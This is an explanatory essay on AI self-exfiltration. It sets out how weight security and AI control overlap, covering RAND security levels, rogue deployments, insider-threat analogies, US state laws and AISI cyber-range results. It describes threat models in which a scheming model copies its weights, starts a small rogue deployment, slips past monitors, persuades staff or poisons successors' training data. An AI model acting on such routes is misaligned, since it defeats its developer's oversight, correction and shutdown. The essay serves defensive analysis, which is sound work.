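# Self-exfiltration: where securing model weights and controlling AI systems meet

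## What self-exfiltration is, and which two kinds of work try to prevent it

Self-exfiltration is when an AI model copies its own weights, the numbers it learned in training, to machines that its developer does not control. Two groups work to prevent it. Security staff who guard an AI company's most valuable files treat it as a theft in which the model itself is the thief. Researchers who study how to safely use a misaligned model, meaning one that pursues aims its developer did not intend, treat it as one way such a model could escape its developer's control.

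### Weights, and why a copy is enough

A large language model, the kind of system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, consists mostly of a very long list of numbers called weights. During training, a program feeds the model huge amounts of text and repeatedly adjusts the weights until the model predicts the text well. A computer can then load the weights and calculate a reply to whatever a user types, which engineers call inference. The weights of a leading model take up terabytes of storage, according to *Securing AI Model Weights*, a 2024 report by the American research organization RAND.

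Most of the cost of a model goes into producing the file that holds its weights. RAND cites reported training costs of $78 million for OpenAI's GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, and anyone who wanted to rebuild such a model from scratch would also need the training data and the know-how. Someone with a copy of the file needs only the computing power for inference, which RAND priced in 2024 at under half a cent per 750 words or so, and the model's architecture, the layout of calculations that the weights fit into. The structure of the file may reveal that architecture.

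A copy of the weights lacks most of the developer's safeguards. Many are programs on the developer's servers that log conversations and flag or block suspicious requests, and these aren't part of the weights. Other safeguards, such as refusing to help build a weapon, are trained into the weights and so are copied with them, but whoever holds the copy can remove them with further training. Redwood Research's *AI catastrophes and rogue deployments*, a June 2024 post by Buck Shlegeris, lists this retraining among the expected consequences of weights getting out. The NTIA, a US government agency that studied openly released models, observed that people who run a model locally are harder to monitor than people who use it through the developer's website.

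A leak is also hard to undo. RAND counted one definite case, and arguably a second, in which one of the most capable models of its time leaked permanently. It cited press reports about a Meta model in 2023 and a model from the French company Mistral in early 2024.

### The three machines behind an AI agent

An agent is a model that works through a task on its own, taking one action after another. People often speak of the machine an agent runs on, as if there were only one. Redwood Research's *A basic systems architecture for AI agents that do autonomous research*, also by Shlegeris, describes three, which will nearly always be logically separate and will probably be separate pieces of hardware too:

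- The inference server holds the weights. Text goes in and text comes out, and many services in the company share it.
- The scaffold server runs the agent loop. This is an ordinary program that keeps the record of the task, sends it to the inference server and acts on the reply.
- The execution server runs the code that the agent writes, normally inside a sandbox, an isolated computing environment in which the agent's actions are meant to stay.

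Suppose an employee asks an agent to speed up a slow program. The scaffold server adds instructions and background to the request and sends it to the inference server. The inference server replies with a proposed action, such as a command that times each part of the program. The scaffold server passes the command to the execution server, which runs it and returns the output. The scaffold server then adds the output to the earlier text and sends it all to the inference server. This loop repeats until the agent declares the job done or gets stuck.

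The scaffold can run a safety check before carrying out a proposed action. Shlegeris gives the example of asking a weaker but more trusted model whether the action looks acceptable. Depending on the answer, the scaffold lets the action through, holds it for human review, or discards it and asks for another.

When Shlegeris uses Claude as an agent on his laptop, its commands run on the laptop, but its weights are in a datacenter run by Anthropic, Claude's developer. This separation matters for self-exfiltration because, from the laptop, the agent has no better access to the weights than any outside hacker.

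This separation has exceptions. In small set-ups, the scaffold and the execution server are often the same computer. The company Sakana AI ran its "AI scientist" agent that way, and the agent once used so much disk space that the computer crashed. This arrangement exposes the agent loop, though the weights may still be elsewhere. Using agents for AI research is a more serious exception, because some of that research probably requires the weights to be on the execution server, where the agent's commands run. An agent that writes the company's own software is also indirectly connected to the other servers, since they may later run its code.

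### Four events that people confuse

With the machines apart, it becomes easier to say what has happened when a model "escapes".

An agent leaves a sandbox when its actions get beyond the execution server and reach something they should not, such as the open internet. The model itself keeps running where it ran before. An agent powered by OpenAI models left a test environment in this sense in July 2026 and, as Scientific American reported, broke into Hugging Face, an online hub for AI models. *But have the weights left the server* (2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, demanded that OpenAI show that the model had not also copied itself somewhere. Several commenters thought a copy unlikely because the weights would be on separate, better guarded machines. One of them conceded that this was a guess about OpenAI's set-up, and the post argued that outsiders should not have to guess.

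Self-exfiltration is when an AI system copies its full weights from wherever the developer keeps them to machines outside the developer's control. Weight theft by people has the same result and differs only in who takes the weights.

In a rogue internal deployment, the model's weights do not have to leave the developer's computers. A copy of the model runs there, but the developer's safety measures do not apply to it.

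| Event | Who acts | Where the model runs afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Leaving a sandbox | The model, as an agent | On the developer's inference server, as before |
| Self-exfiltration | The model | On machines the developer does not control |
| Weight theft | People inside or outside the company | On machines the thieves choose |
| Rogue internal deployment | The model, an employee or an outside hacker | On the developer's own computers, without its safeguards |

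The rows overlap. Jan Leike's *Self-exfiltration is a key dangerous capability* (2023), the post that named the danger, counts it as self-exfiltration when a model persuades an employee to copy it or copies itself because somebody told it to. Each case involves both a person and the model, so which one to call the thief is partly a matter of choice. People can also cause rogue internal deployments. Shlegeris imagines hackers who break into a company, fail to get the weights out, and instead run the model on the company's computers and use it remotely.

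A commenter on the LessWrong post raised the possibility that the agent loop could move to an outside computer while the weights stay where they are. The loop would keep sending requests to the developer's inference server. This is not self-exfiltration, since no weights have moved, and the developer could end it by refusing the requests. But the developer would first have to notice that the loop was running elsewhere, and checking only the weights would not reveal that.

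### Weight security and AI control

Weight security is work to stop anyone or anything from making an unauthorized copy of the weights. It has failed as soon as such a copy exists, even if no harm ever comes of it. RAND's report gave the field a scale of five security levels, each defined by the attackers that a system at that level should be able to stop:

- SL1: amateurs, such as hobbyist hackers, and attackers who try many targets at random.
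- SL2: professional hackers who make moderate or untargeted attempts.
- SL3: cybercrime syndicates and insiders, including disgruntled employees.
- SL4: most standard operations by leading state-sponsored groups and intelligence agencies.
- SL5: most top-priority operations by the world's most capable states.

Each level includes all the measures of the levels below it. Systems at the first four levels can "likely" thwart their attackers, but SL5 requires only that one could plausibly claim this, and RAND judged in 2024 that nobody could yet reach SL5. The experts RAND consulted mostly agreed about SL1 and SL2 but disagreed widely about the highest levels. Some thought the SL3 measures would be enough against every attacker, while others thought no system could ever seriously hinder a top-priority operation by a leading state. The scale is therefore more reliable for classifying attackers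 than for predicting which measures will stop them.

In *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights*, Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues (2026) kept the original levels for weights and built a parallel scale for the know-how behind AI models. They consider weights easier to protect because a company can gather them on a few secured servers, whereas know-how is spread across code, documents, conversations and people's heads.

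AI control is work to prevent serious harm from a model even if the model is misaligned and tries to cause it. *Prioritizing threats for AI control*, by Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, sets the threshold for harm at existential problems, which threaten humanity's survival or long-term future, and requires the measures to work even while the AI tries to subvert them. Alignment is the attempt to give a model the right aims, and a developer who relies on control does not need to know whether alignment has worked. Control tools include monitoring by other models, human review of suspicious actions and limits on what an agent can access.

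In many cases, weight security fails without control failing, or the reverse. If a foreign state steals a model that has no bad aims of its own, weight security has failed, but control isn't meant to prevent that kind of theft. If a misaligned model quietly sabotages the safety research its developer assigned to it, control has failed even though the weights never moved. Greenblatt treats such sabotage as a separate category of threat. A rogue internal deployment can also happen without any unauthorized copy, for instance when an agent that already has the weights for its work runs them in a way nobody approved. Self-exfiltration by a misaligned model, however, breaches weight security by definition and also puts the model beyond the reach of nearly everything control relies on.

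### Where the idea came from

Leike wrote his post in 2023, while working at OpenAI. Researchers had begun to test language models for dangerous abilities, such as helping with bioweapons, persuading people and finding security flaws. Leike argued that for concerns about misalignment, the most important question was whether a model could exfiltrate itself.

Leike defined control of a model as its owner's ability to take it down, restrict access to it, move it or delete it. While the model runs on the owner's servers, an accident may do harm, but the owner can stop it once somebody notices. After a copy has left, the owner depends on whoever runs the new machines, and further copies are so easy to make that nobody can count on finding them all. So a model that is able to leave stays only if it does not seriously try to go. Leike put the burden on the developer to prove that such a model was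 aligned well enough not to try.

He also saw a drawback to better security, because the models that could still get past it would be more capable and so able to cause more harm. He did not expect an escaped model to keep up with the leading developers, since it would lack the computing power to improve itself. He thought it would more likely find a way to pay for its own cloud computing, perhaps through crime.

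The best models of 2023 were, in Leike's words, "still pretty bad" at the dangerous tasks that researchers were measuring, but models have since improved. The Cognitive Revolution's *All Compute Is Food*, an interview with Jeffrey Ladish of the research group Palisade, describes tests in which openly available models took over new servers, installed copies of themselves and started them running. These tests show more about what a model could do after escaping than about whether it could escape, because anyone can download an open model and it has no guarded datacenter to get out of. Leike had expected spreading from server to server to be easier than the escape itself.

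In June 2024, Shlegeris proposed a broader category than Leike's, based on whether the safety measures still apply to a model rather than where it is running. He defined a rogue deployment as any deployment of a model without those measures. This includes a stolen copy, a self-exfiltrated copy and an unmonitored copy inside the company. He then divided AI catastrophes into two groups. In the first, all the safeguards are running but fail to catch what the model is doing. In the second, something goes wrong that lets a rogue deployment start, and the rogue deployment then causes the catastrophe.

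Shlegeris made this division because the two steps differ so much in difficulty. A model that is not vastly cleverer than people would need a great many actions to cause harm on a global scale, and the safeguards could catch it at each one. Starting a rogue deployment might take only a few actions, and nobody would be watching what the model did afterwards. Shlegeris also objected to the usual division of labor, in which safety staff deal with harm under working safeguards and security staff deal with rogue deployments. He wrote that, at least where control is concerned, safety staff should treat both as their problem, because a scheming model's best plan would quite likely include a rogue deployment.

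METR, an independent evaluator, has since applied the concept to real companies. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) examined AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR defines a rogue deployment slightly differently, by whether a group of agents is running autonomously without human knowledge or permission rather than by whether safeguards are in place. It concluded that the agents of that time could plausibly have started small rogue deployments but could not have made them highly robust against the companies' defenses. It expected such deployments to become substantially more robust within months.

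If a single event can defeat both weight security and control, it matters how many defenses, and which ones, serve both goals. An upload limit, which caps how much data can leave the machines that hold the weights, should hinder both a spy and a model, but a program that checks an agent's proposed actions does little against a human thief. It also matters whether control is still useful if weight security fails and someone else has the weights, and how much weight security protects anyone if control fails and a misaligned model is already at work inside the company.

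## The view that a model stealing itself is one more insider threat

Most companies already guard against insider threats, meaning people who abuse access the company gave them. An AI agent working inside its developer looks much like one, since it has an account, a list of tasks and good reasons to use sensitive systems. If the comparison holds, the defenses that stop a disloyal engineer from stealing the weights should also work against self-exfiltration, and weight security and AI control are largely the same job.

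### The two-part safety case

Shlegeris makes the fullest argument for this view in the post where Redwood Research introduced rogue deployments. The post is about safety cases, which are structured arguments that a system is safe enough to use. A safety case is easy to make for a weak model, because the model couldn't cause a catastrophe even if it tried. Shlegeris considers models for which that argument fails, because they would be dangerous if nobody took precautions. He reserves "catastrophe" for the final harm, such as an AI starting a war or amassing power. He doesn't count an escape from the datacenter, because it only makes the final harm more likely and harder to prevent.

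The developer of such a model has to show that, while the safety measures apply, the AI will not directly cause a catastrophe and no rogue deployment will begin. These two claims match the two groups into which he divides catastrophes, so together they cover every case.

The second claim is harder to defend, because a rogue deployment may take only a few actions, while a catastrophe under working safeguards would take many. Shlegeris thinks a model with access to its own weights might start a rogue deployment with about twenty lines of simple code.

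Suppose, for illustration, that monitoring has a 2 percent chance of catching any one suspicious action. A plan that needs 300 such actions would go unnoticed about once in 430 attempts, while a plan that needs five would go unnoticed about nine times in ten. The first rogue deployment could also be small. Shlegeris imagines one with ten GPUs, the chips that run AI models, for an hour. That could be enough for thousands of unchecked actions, all spent looking for a way to set up a longer-lasting deployment.

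The calculation overstates the safeguards' protection in one respect, because it treats each check as independent. A trick that fooled the monitor once might fool it every time, and Shlegeris lists this among the ways a catastrophe could happen with all the safeguards running. He also suggests that a model might corrupt its successors' aims by tampering with their training data, which could be an exception to the rule that catastrophes take many actions. Either possibility would make the first claim harder to defend. Much of the safety case depends on preventing rogue deployments, but a developer that prevented them all would still have to address other risks.

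Security staff would normally prevent rogue deployments by taking access away. That works poorly with an agent that writes the company's software or helps train its models, because the agent probably needs some of the same access to do its job that it could use to start a rogue deployment. Somebody has to monitor how the agent uses that access, which is a problem AI control researchers study. This is a good reason for safety staff to be responsible for both claims, as Shlegeris wants, rather than leave the second to security staff.

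Shlegeris then considers who might attack. The attacker could be a scheming model, meaning a misaligned model that hides its aims until it sees an opportunity. It could also be an insider, from a spy to a senior executive, or an outside hacker. These attackers may also work together, and a spy in the company would very likely work with hackers outside it. Redwood Research's post ends by conjecturing that guarding against rogue insiders and outside attackers "might mostly suffice" for guarding against schemers. He suggests that AI companies' ordinary security might therefore protect everyone from schemers of human-level ability, even if the companies never take scheming seriously.

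He calls this a hot take and doesn't argue for it at length. The best support for it is that defenses against the two threats overlap. In *AI Security with Jeffrey Ladish*, Filan asked how similar stopping an AI from escaping is to stopping people from stealing it. Ladish, who had earlier helped build Anthropic's security team, named several measures that serve both purposes. Ensuring that no single employee can take the weights also helps against a model that tries to compromise an employee. Dividing up permissions restricts a model as well as a person. Staff can search the logs for odd activity without knowing beforehand whether a hacker, an employee or a model is behind it.

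### Where a model differs from an employee

An AI agent most resembles a human insider in the access it has. An engineer who works on the weights must be able to read them, and so must an agent with the same job. For both, a company can limit access to what the task requires, record its use and require approval for anything unusual. An agent on a customer's laptop has no such access, so it is not an insider in this sense.

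The comparison with insider threats first fails for rules that require a second person's approval. Such rules work because two employees are unlikely to both be disloyal. If one employee in a thousand is a spy, and the spies are unconnected, two employees picked at random will both be spies about one time in a million. Two copies of a model have the same weights, so if one is misaligned, the other very probably is too. If the model has a one-in-a-thousand chance of being misaligned, the chance that both copies are misaligned is still close to one in a thousand. The second approval therefore has to come from a person or a different model. Copies may still fail to work together, for instance if they can't communicate. Ladish says that many control schemes divide permissions so that even several AI systems together lack what they would need to escape.

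A model might persuade the human approvers to help it, a risk that Ladish considers underrated. Filan objected that companies already worry about rivals planting spies on their staff. Ladish replied that a spy can rarely win over several colleagues, whereas a very persuasive AI might, either through months of close collaboration with an employee or just with a good story about why some favor is useful. He thought technical controls would "basically fall apart" against a system that could recruit several people. He suspected that even superhuman hacking might be easier to defend against, because a company can physically disconnect a computer, while the people who study a model have to read what it writes. He did not know when AI would become that persuasive. Filan suggested increasing the number of people a model would have to win over before it could ruin the company. Ladish preferred this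 extension of an ordinary insider defense to making each employee harder to persuade.

An agent also works faster than an employee and doesn't sleep, so security staff have less time to notice an attack and respond. But the developer can use the scaffold to hold back any proposed action before it runs, a control no employer has over an engineer.

Much of ordinary insider defense relies on deterrence. An engineer who considers selling the weights risks losing a career and going to prison, but a model faces neither risk. The developer can retrain or delete a model that it catches, but a misaligned model that expects this may have more reason to act early. Some of the usual ways of corrupting an employee, such as the bribes and threats against family that Ladish mentions, also fail because a model has no bank account or relatives. The nearest equivalent is to tamper with the model's training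 data so that it already serves someone else when training ends.

The developer gains most from testing. It can stage a thousand opportunities for the model to steal the weights, see what the model does, change the training and start again, which nobody could do with an employee. Ladish complains that security teams get very little evidence about whether their defenses work. A company that has found no trace of state hackers may have missed them, or they may not have tried yet. The developer can get some of the missing evidence by ordering a model to attack its defenses. Tests are less reliable evidence of the model's own aims, because a misaligned model that recognizes a test has a strong reason to behave well in it, and retraining after a failed test may only teach the model to recognize the next one.

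Shlegeris's conjecture therefore holds up better for defenses that limit and record what anyone can do than for those that rely on people fearing punishment or judging independently of one another.

### How strong this insider has become

The conjecture is also limited, because Shlegeris made his claim about safety only for schemers of human-level ability. Ladish similarly thinks AI control is unlikely to succeed against a sufficiently clever system. On December 1, 2026, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests leading models, published *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy*, which made it clearer how close current models are to these limits.

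Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the simulated network of a fictional company that does sensitive commercial research. The network has separate corporate, management and research sections, a dedicated workstation for administrators, signed or encrypted internal traffic and automated protection on its machines. The American security firm SpecterOps helped build it, and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre helped review its security. Unlike in earlier tests, the institute did not plant a way in. It told each model to gain administrative control of the Windows systems in the research section and gave it no further guidance.

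Mathur, in *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation*, gives the number of runs, and Help Net Security gives the times and costs:

| Model | Runs that reached the goal | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 of 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 of 11 completed | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | None | – | – |

An unrelated technical fault ended a twelfth run of GPT-6 Astra early. Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that the fastest run took 5 hours and 18 minutes and cost about $50. The institute had spent five months building the network and had predicted that no model released in 2026 would beat it. Progress had been quick. In April, AISI reported that Claude Mythos Preview had become the first model to finish an easier, weakly defended network, succeeding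 in 3 of 10 attempts.

Several conditions favored the models. The institute had switched off the models' safeguards against hacking. It had also disabled a group of Windows protections that did not work well with the simulation, and the systems lacked the security updates issued since September. Automated protection ran on the network, but no security team, human or AI, was there to respond to an attack. A set-up error also gave the models more access to internal systems than the institute had intended, though it did not give them login credentials.

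The set-up error is a serious flaw for judging what an outside hacker could do with these models. It matters less for the insider question, because an agent used by its developer already starts inside the network and often has credentials. According to Mathur, the next version of the test will compare starting inside the network with starting outside it.

The larger gap is the lack of a security team in the experiment, since insider defense and AI control both depend on somebody noticing an attack in time. Peter Haigh of the National Cyber Security Centre warned, according to Help Net Security, that the result does not prove that a model could evade a capable security team, or that AI can reliably break into any hardened organization. The institute also told the models to attack, so the runs are no evidence that a model would do so unasked. The task was to take over computers, which did not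 test whether a model could move terabytes of weights out of a datacenter.

Even so, the network's barriers failed in every completed run by either Astra model. AISI concluded that the models had found routes that nobody had planted for them, and Help Net Security reports that they ran experiments and built their own tools to do so. On RAND's scale, protection against insiders begins at SL3, where the typical insider is a disgruntled employee. Few disgruntled employees could do original security research and take over a hardened network in under a day. A company that pictures its AI agents that way is preparing for too weak an opponent, and would do better to picture a professional hacker with an employee's access. Shlegeris's conjecture can hold only if "guarding against rogue insiders" includes guarding against very skilled ones, and the companies admit that they are weak there.

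### Whether the law treats the two as one problem

*California Senate Bill 53* (2025), or SB 53, has been in force since January 2026. Developers of the largest models must publish a safety framework and comply with it if their yearly revenue exceeds $500 million. The framework must cover ten subjects, and weight theft and loss of control fall under different ones. One is how the company secures unreleased weights against unauthorized changes or transfer "by internal or external parties". Another is catastrophic risk from the company's own use of its models, including the risk that a model circumvents oversight.

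Self-exfiltration could belong under either subject. SB 53 does not define "party", so it is unclear whether a model can be an internal party. The choice has some practical effect because developers must send summaries of their assessments of the risks from internal use to the state, normally every three months, and the law sets no such schedule for weight security. A company could comply by having its security team write one part of the framework and its safety team another, the division of labor Shlegeris objects to.

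SB 53 also separates the two in its list of incidents that developers must report within 15 days. Theft or exfiltration of weights and loss of control have separate headings, and each is reportable only if it results in death or bodily injury. A theft that injures nobody is therefore not reportable under either heading, whether a spy or the model carried it out. The model's escape might still be reportable under another heading, which covers a model that deceives its developer to subvert controls or monitoring. The deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it and show a materially higher catastrophic risk. This heading does not cover a human thief who deceives the company in the same way.

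New York's law, the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, uses almost the same words as SB 53. It has the same two framework subjects and the same kinds of incident, but shortens the reporting deadline to 72 hours. The law firm Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* explains that an amendment deliberately brought the act closer to SB 53 and reduced the maximum penalty for a first violation from $10 million to $1 million. The act will take effect on January 1, 2027, according to the New York State Senate's statute page.

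The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025) comes closest to the insider view. The code is voluntary, and CSET, a research center at Georgetown University, describes it as a tool to help companies comply with the EU's AI Act. Companies that adopt it must specify which attackers their security should stop, insiders included. ASIS, an association of security professionals, lists the four measures that the code then requires against insiders:

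- background checks on staff and contractors who could get access to unreleased weights or the systems that manage them
- training in how to recognize and report insider threats
- sandboxes around models, to reduce the risk of self-exfiltration
- checks of the training data for signs of tampering

This part of the code sets a single duty that covers disloyal engineers, models that try to escape, and models that an enemy has corrupted through their training data. The duty covers loss of control only in part, because a sandbox against self-exfiltration does little to stop a model that stays where it is and sabotages its work. Elsewhere, the code deals with loss of control more broadly, as one of the risks that companies must assess before they release a model.

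## The view that weight security must come first

A developer can apply AI control only on its own servers. If someone copies the weights and runs the model elsewhere, the developer can't monitor that copy, have staff review its suspicious actions or limit what it can access. Some people who work on AI risk conclude that weight security has to come first. They argue that as long as a foreign intelligence service could take the weights at will, the developer's work on control wouldn't stop the thief from using the stolen copy however it chose.

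### How a theft undoes control

Someone who steals a model can retrain it to stop refusing requests. They can also run it without the safeguards on the commercial version, as the Greek news site Protothema points out. *Securing AI from exfiltration*, a multipliercg newsletter post that recruits people to work on the problem, says that terrorists might use a stolen model to create a bioweapon, or that a state might use one in its military, surveillance and economy to make a totalitarian regime permanent. These are good reasons to protect the weights, but they don't yet show that control depends on weight security, because in these cases people cause the harm, not the model.

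Control depends on weight security when a stolen model is misaligned and its developer hasn't noticed. In the developer's datacenter, control would limit the damage. The thief gets a model with the same hidden aims but without those limits, probably wants a lot of work out of it quickly, and may take a few weeks without incident as proof that it is loyal. The multipliercg list includes a similar case, in which a state or company steals a model that can improve itself, gives it computing power without adequate control measures, and ends up with a superintelligence it can't control. For the misaligned model, such a theft has much the same result as self-exfiltration, without the risk of attempting it. A model that understood this might have a reason to leave its weights badly guarded.

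A thief such as a foreign state has competent engineers and no more wish than the developer to lose control of an AI, so it could set up its own control measures. But these take work to build. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (ai.rud.is, 2026), a security blog's summary of Anthropic's report, describes how the company monitors its own internal use of AI. Other Claude models read a sample of the traffic, a second stage filters out false alarms, and researchers read about 50 suspicious cases a week. Anthropic acknowledges that this set-up still has gaps. Whoever stole one model's weights would have to build something similar and believe that it was worth the delay.

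Theft may also take away the time a developer needs to be careful. In an essay published on November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said American models were generally six to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. Sambad English's *Anthropic postpones next AI model release to focus on safety work* reports that he also proposed that companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a newly trained model to help develop a more powerful one. A single 90-day wait would use up between a quarter and a half of that lead. Amodei thinks the lead is large enough for reasonable precautions, and the commentator Zvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees and thinks it gives even more room than Amodei allows. But if a rival stole the new model during the wait, the developer would lose its lead in that model, and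 anyone inside the company who wanted to shorten the next wait would have a much better argument.

The security needed depends on how badly states want the weights. *The Checklist*, a post on the Alignment Forum, predicts that the weights of an AI able to transform the economy will be among the most sought-after resources in geopolitics. It calls for defenses against all but the most sophisticated state attacks. One commenter replied that this sounded like SL4, which should stop a state's routine operations but not its top-priority ones, and that stealing such valuable weights would surely be a top priority. The commenter thinks that having "extreme security" by the time AI substantially accelerates progress is the most important intervention "on current margins in short timelines".

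"On current margins" means that an extra person or dollar would now do the most good in security, which could be true simply because there is so little of it. The claim doesn't imply that control is worthless until the weights are safe.

### What the thief does not get

A theft adds a new danger, but the developer still has the original model and goes on using it for its most sensitive work. According to Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026), Anthropic wrote in its August report that Claude produces a "large majority" of the code that goes into the company's production software. Anthropic also wrote that AI makes its research significantly faster, though it did not yet believe the speed had doubled. If Claude were misaligned, it could put flaws into that code whether or not a spy had a copy of it, and control would be the main protection.

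The original will matter more than the copy for as long as it performs most of the tasks, which depends largely on computing power. In July 2026, Hindustan Times' *Anthropic, Nvidia and Big AI* quoted Amodei's argument that China makes too few chips to build more powerful models than the United States without American chips. Washington lets approved Chinese buyers purchase some of Nvidia's H200 chips but blocks the newer Blackwell chips entirely. The official in charge told Congress that the number of H200s shipped so far was "trivial". A thief who is short of chips can run fewer copies of a stolen model and will take longer to train a successor. The theft therefore closes the gap only until the original developer trains its next model, unless the thief steals that one too.

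This reply is convincing about the race to build better models but much less convincing about misuse. In the UK AI Security Institute's test described earlier, GPT-6.2 Astra took over a hardened network at a median cost of $168, so a thief who wanted a stolen model for hacking could do a great deal with a modest number of chips. So could a misaligned model that only needs a foothold, since Shlegeris's small rogue deployment needed ten GPUs for an hour.

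The argument about chip limits also holds only if the thief is China. An American competitor that received stolen weights would have plenty of computing power, though it would be taking an enormous legal risk. A government with its own large datacenters would have the computing power without the legal risk. So the value of weight security partly depends on export controls, which AI companies don't decide.

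### How secure the weights are now

On December 4, 2026, the Financial Times reported that security assessments had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or slightly below SL3. Free Press Journal (2026) quotes Brianna Rosen, a former White House National Security Council official who has studied the security of both companies. She said that they were "not even fully at Rand SL-3" and that this was well below what it would take to stop a country like China. Two people familiar with the matter disclosed the ratings, and Reuters could not verify the report, according to Daily Sabah's *OpenAI, Anthropic models vulnerable to state-backed hackers*. Neither company disputes its rating in the replies that Protothema summarizes. Anthropic said that countering advanced state-backed threats would take more investment and cooperation with the government. OpenAI said that it used several layers of protection,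 including AI tools.

According to ai.rud.is's summary, Anthropic had already conceded in its August risk report that its protections are designed to stop cybercriminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or states that chain together previously unknown software flaws. Anthropic added that no leading AI developer, itself included, meets the higher standard of protecting against those attackers. It listed ten security measures, such as limits on outgoing data and a second person's approval for access to the weights. But it blacked out its caveats on six of the ten without identifying which six, so outsiders can't judge where the weak points are.

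Anthropic calls this standard ASL-3, short for AI Safety Level 3, which is easy to confuse with RAND's SL3. RAND's level includes protection against insiders such as disgruntled employees. Anthropic narrowed its own protection against insiders in May 2025, the same month that, according to its *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, it first put the ASL-3 safeguards into effect. The standard had explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", but Anthropic's online policy history (2026) records that the company changed a footnote to exclude all sophisticated insiders and all insiders whom a state had compromised. Anthropic still promised to guard against "basic" insider risk, which the policy defined as risk from people without even temporary access to systems that process the weights.

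For self-exfiltration, the standard's exclusion of insiders matters more than its exclusion of states. An agent that does AI research may have to work on the machines that hold the weights. A human with the same access would be more than a basic insider under that definition, so a company could fully meet the standard and still have no assurance against either the human or the agent. Anthropic's measures might still stop such an agent, since an upload limit, for instance, applies no matter who is sending the data.

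Anthropic has since recommended a much higher standard for the whole industry. Its rewritten policy of February 2026 calls on companies to guard against insiders, up to and including the chief executive, and to reach SL4, which is at least one level above where the December assessments put Anthropic. Zvi notes these recommendations with approval in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*.

The company also expects securing weights to get harder, and its August report gives three reasons, according to ai.rud.is. Developers keep adding computing power from suppliers whose security varies, which gives attackers more places to try. AI models are improving faster than defenses, so attackers who use them gain an advantage. And as companies make it harder to extract a model's abilities in other ways, stealing the weights becomes more attractive.

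Against all this stands the fact that nobody has publicly documented a state stealing the weights of a leading American model. ynet, an Israeli news site, observes that the Financial Times presented no evidence that Chinese hackers had taken either company's models. The known cases fall short of that:

- Gladstone AI, a firm that advises the US government, heard from officials and datacenter operators about an attack on a top American company's AI datacenter in which somebody stole intellectual property. TIME's *Exclusive Report*, which covers the firm's April 2025 findings, does not specify what the attackers took.
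- American prosecutors charged a Chinese national over an alleged plot to steal AI technology from Google, a case that Arnold (2025), in *High-Risk AI Models Need Military-Grade Security*, cites as an example of catching spies only after they have got in.
- In April 2026, contractors at outside firms gained unauthorized access to several Claude models, including Mythos Preview, which remained within their reach for about two weeks. Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and, according to ai.rud.is, reported that nobody had accessed any weights.

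The lack of a known theft is weak evidence that none has happened. A state that held a copy would have good reason to keep it secret, and the victim might never find out. The April incident fits this concern, since the access had lasted two weeks before Anthropic learned of it, though Anthropic then acted within 90 minutes. The lack of a known theft is better evidence that a stolen model is not already causing serious, visible harm.

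### How long better security would take

On August 25, 2026, RAND published *Achieving AI Model Weight Security Level 3 (SL3)*, a detailed plan for reaching the level that the two companies have, at best, just reached. It sets out 262 security measures against organized cybercrime and insider threats, which address 31 routes of attack that RAND considers highly feasible. RAND adapted the measures from a catalog by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, which should make them familiar to security staff. A company can introduce them step by step, and RAND expects this to take six to 12 months. A company that started on the day of publication would therefore finish between late February and late August 2027.

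Such estimates show what a company could do if it tried. When RAND (2024) announced its original study, it identified several urgent measures, such as gathering all copies of the weights on a few closely monitored systems and giving fewer people access. It said all were feasible within a year and none was in wide use. Two and a half years later, the assessments still put OpenAI and Anthropic no higher than SL3. The urgent measures were not the same as SL3, so the companies have not missed a deadline, but feasibility was evidently not the only obstacle.

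One obstacle to better security is that it slows research. Rosen told the Financial Times that it would mean isolating systems from outside networks, controlling suppliers more strictly and restricting what employees can see. A company that adopts these measures alone falls behind competitors that don't. Anne Neuberger, a former US deputy national security adviser, concluded that the companies "should frankly be required to do a lot more".

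Existing datacenters are another obstacle at the higher security levels. Edouard Harris, who wrote the Gladstone report with his brother Jeremie, told TIME that dozens of datacenters could become "stranded assets" because nobody can upgrade them to the necessary level. The brothers thought that even the most advanced sites then under construction, including OpenAI's Stargate project, were probably vulnerable. Arnold argues that secure datacenters and protected supply chains take years to set up, while AI models improve within months. He wants the government to treat the most dangerous models somewhat like nuclear facilities, with government-audited datacenters and security clearances for staff.

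The most concrete timetable is for SL5. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) turns RAND's description of the level into requirements for AI datacenters and sets a target of 2028 or 2029 for reaching it. The first version contains 43 measures, compared with RAND's 262 for SL3, because it begins with the facilities, hardware and workforce that companies have to plan years ahead. Most of the everyday security work has yet to be added.

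SL4 falls between a plan that would take months and one that would take years, and public estimates of what it would require are much vaguer. The best available indication of what serious security work requires comes from Anthropic. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had delayed training its next frontier model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to protect its weights better and improve the model's alignment. According to Sambad English, he wrote that the company would wait longer if its safety and security work had not progressed enough by then. He said the delay was a precaution and that no incident had prompted it.

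Mathur reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical employees to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards, and was now moving more than 100 others. It had built tightly restricted computing clusters for training and running its most sensitive models. It had also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems, which Amodei called typical of what AI-assisted searches were finding across the industry. The figure is hard to interpret without knowing how serious the issues were, but all of them were present while Anthropic was already training frontier models.

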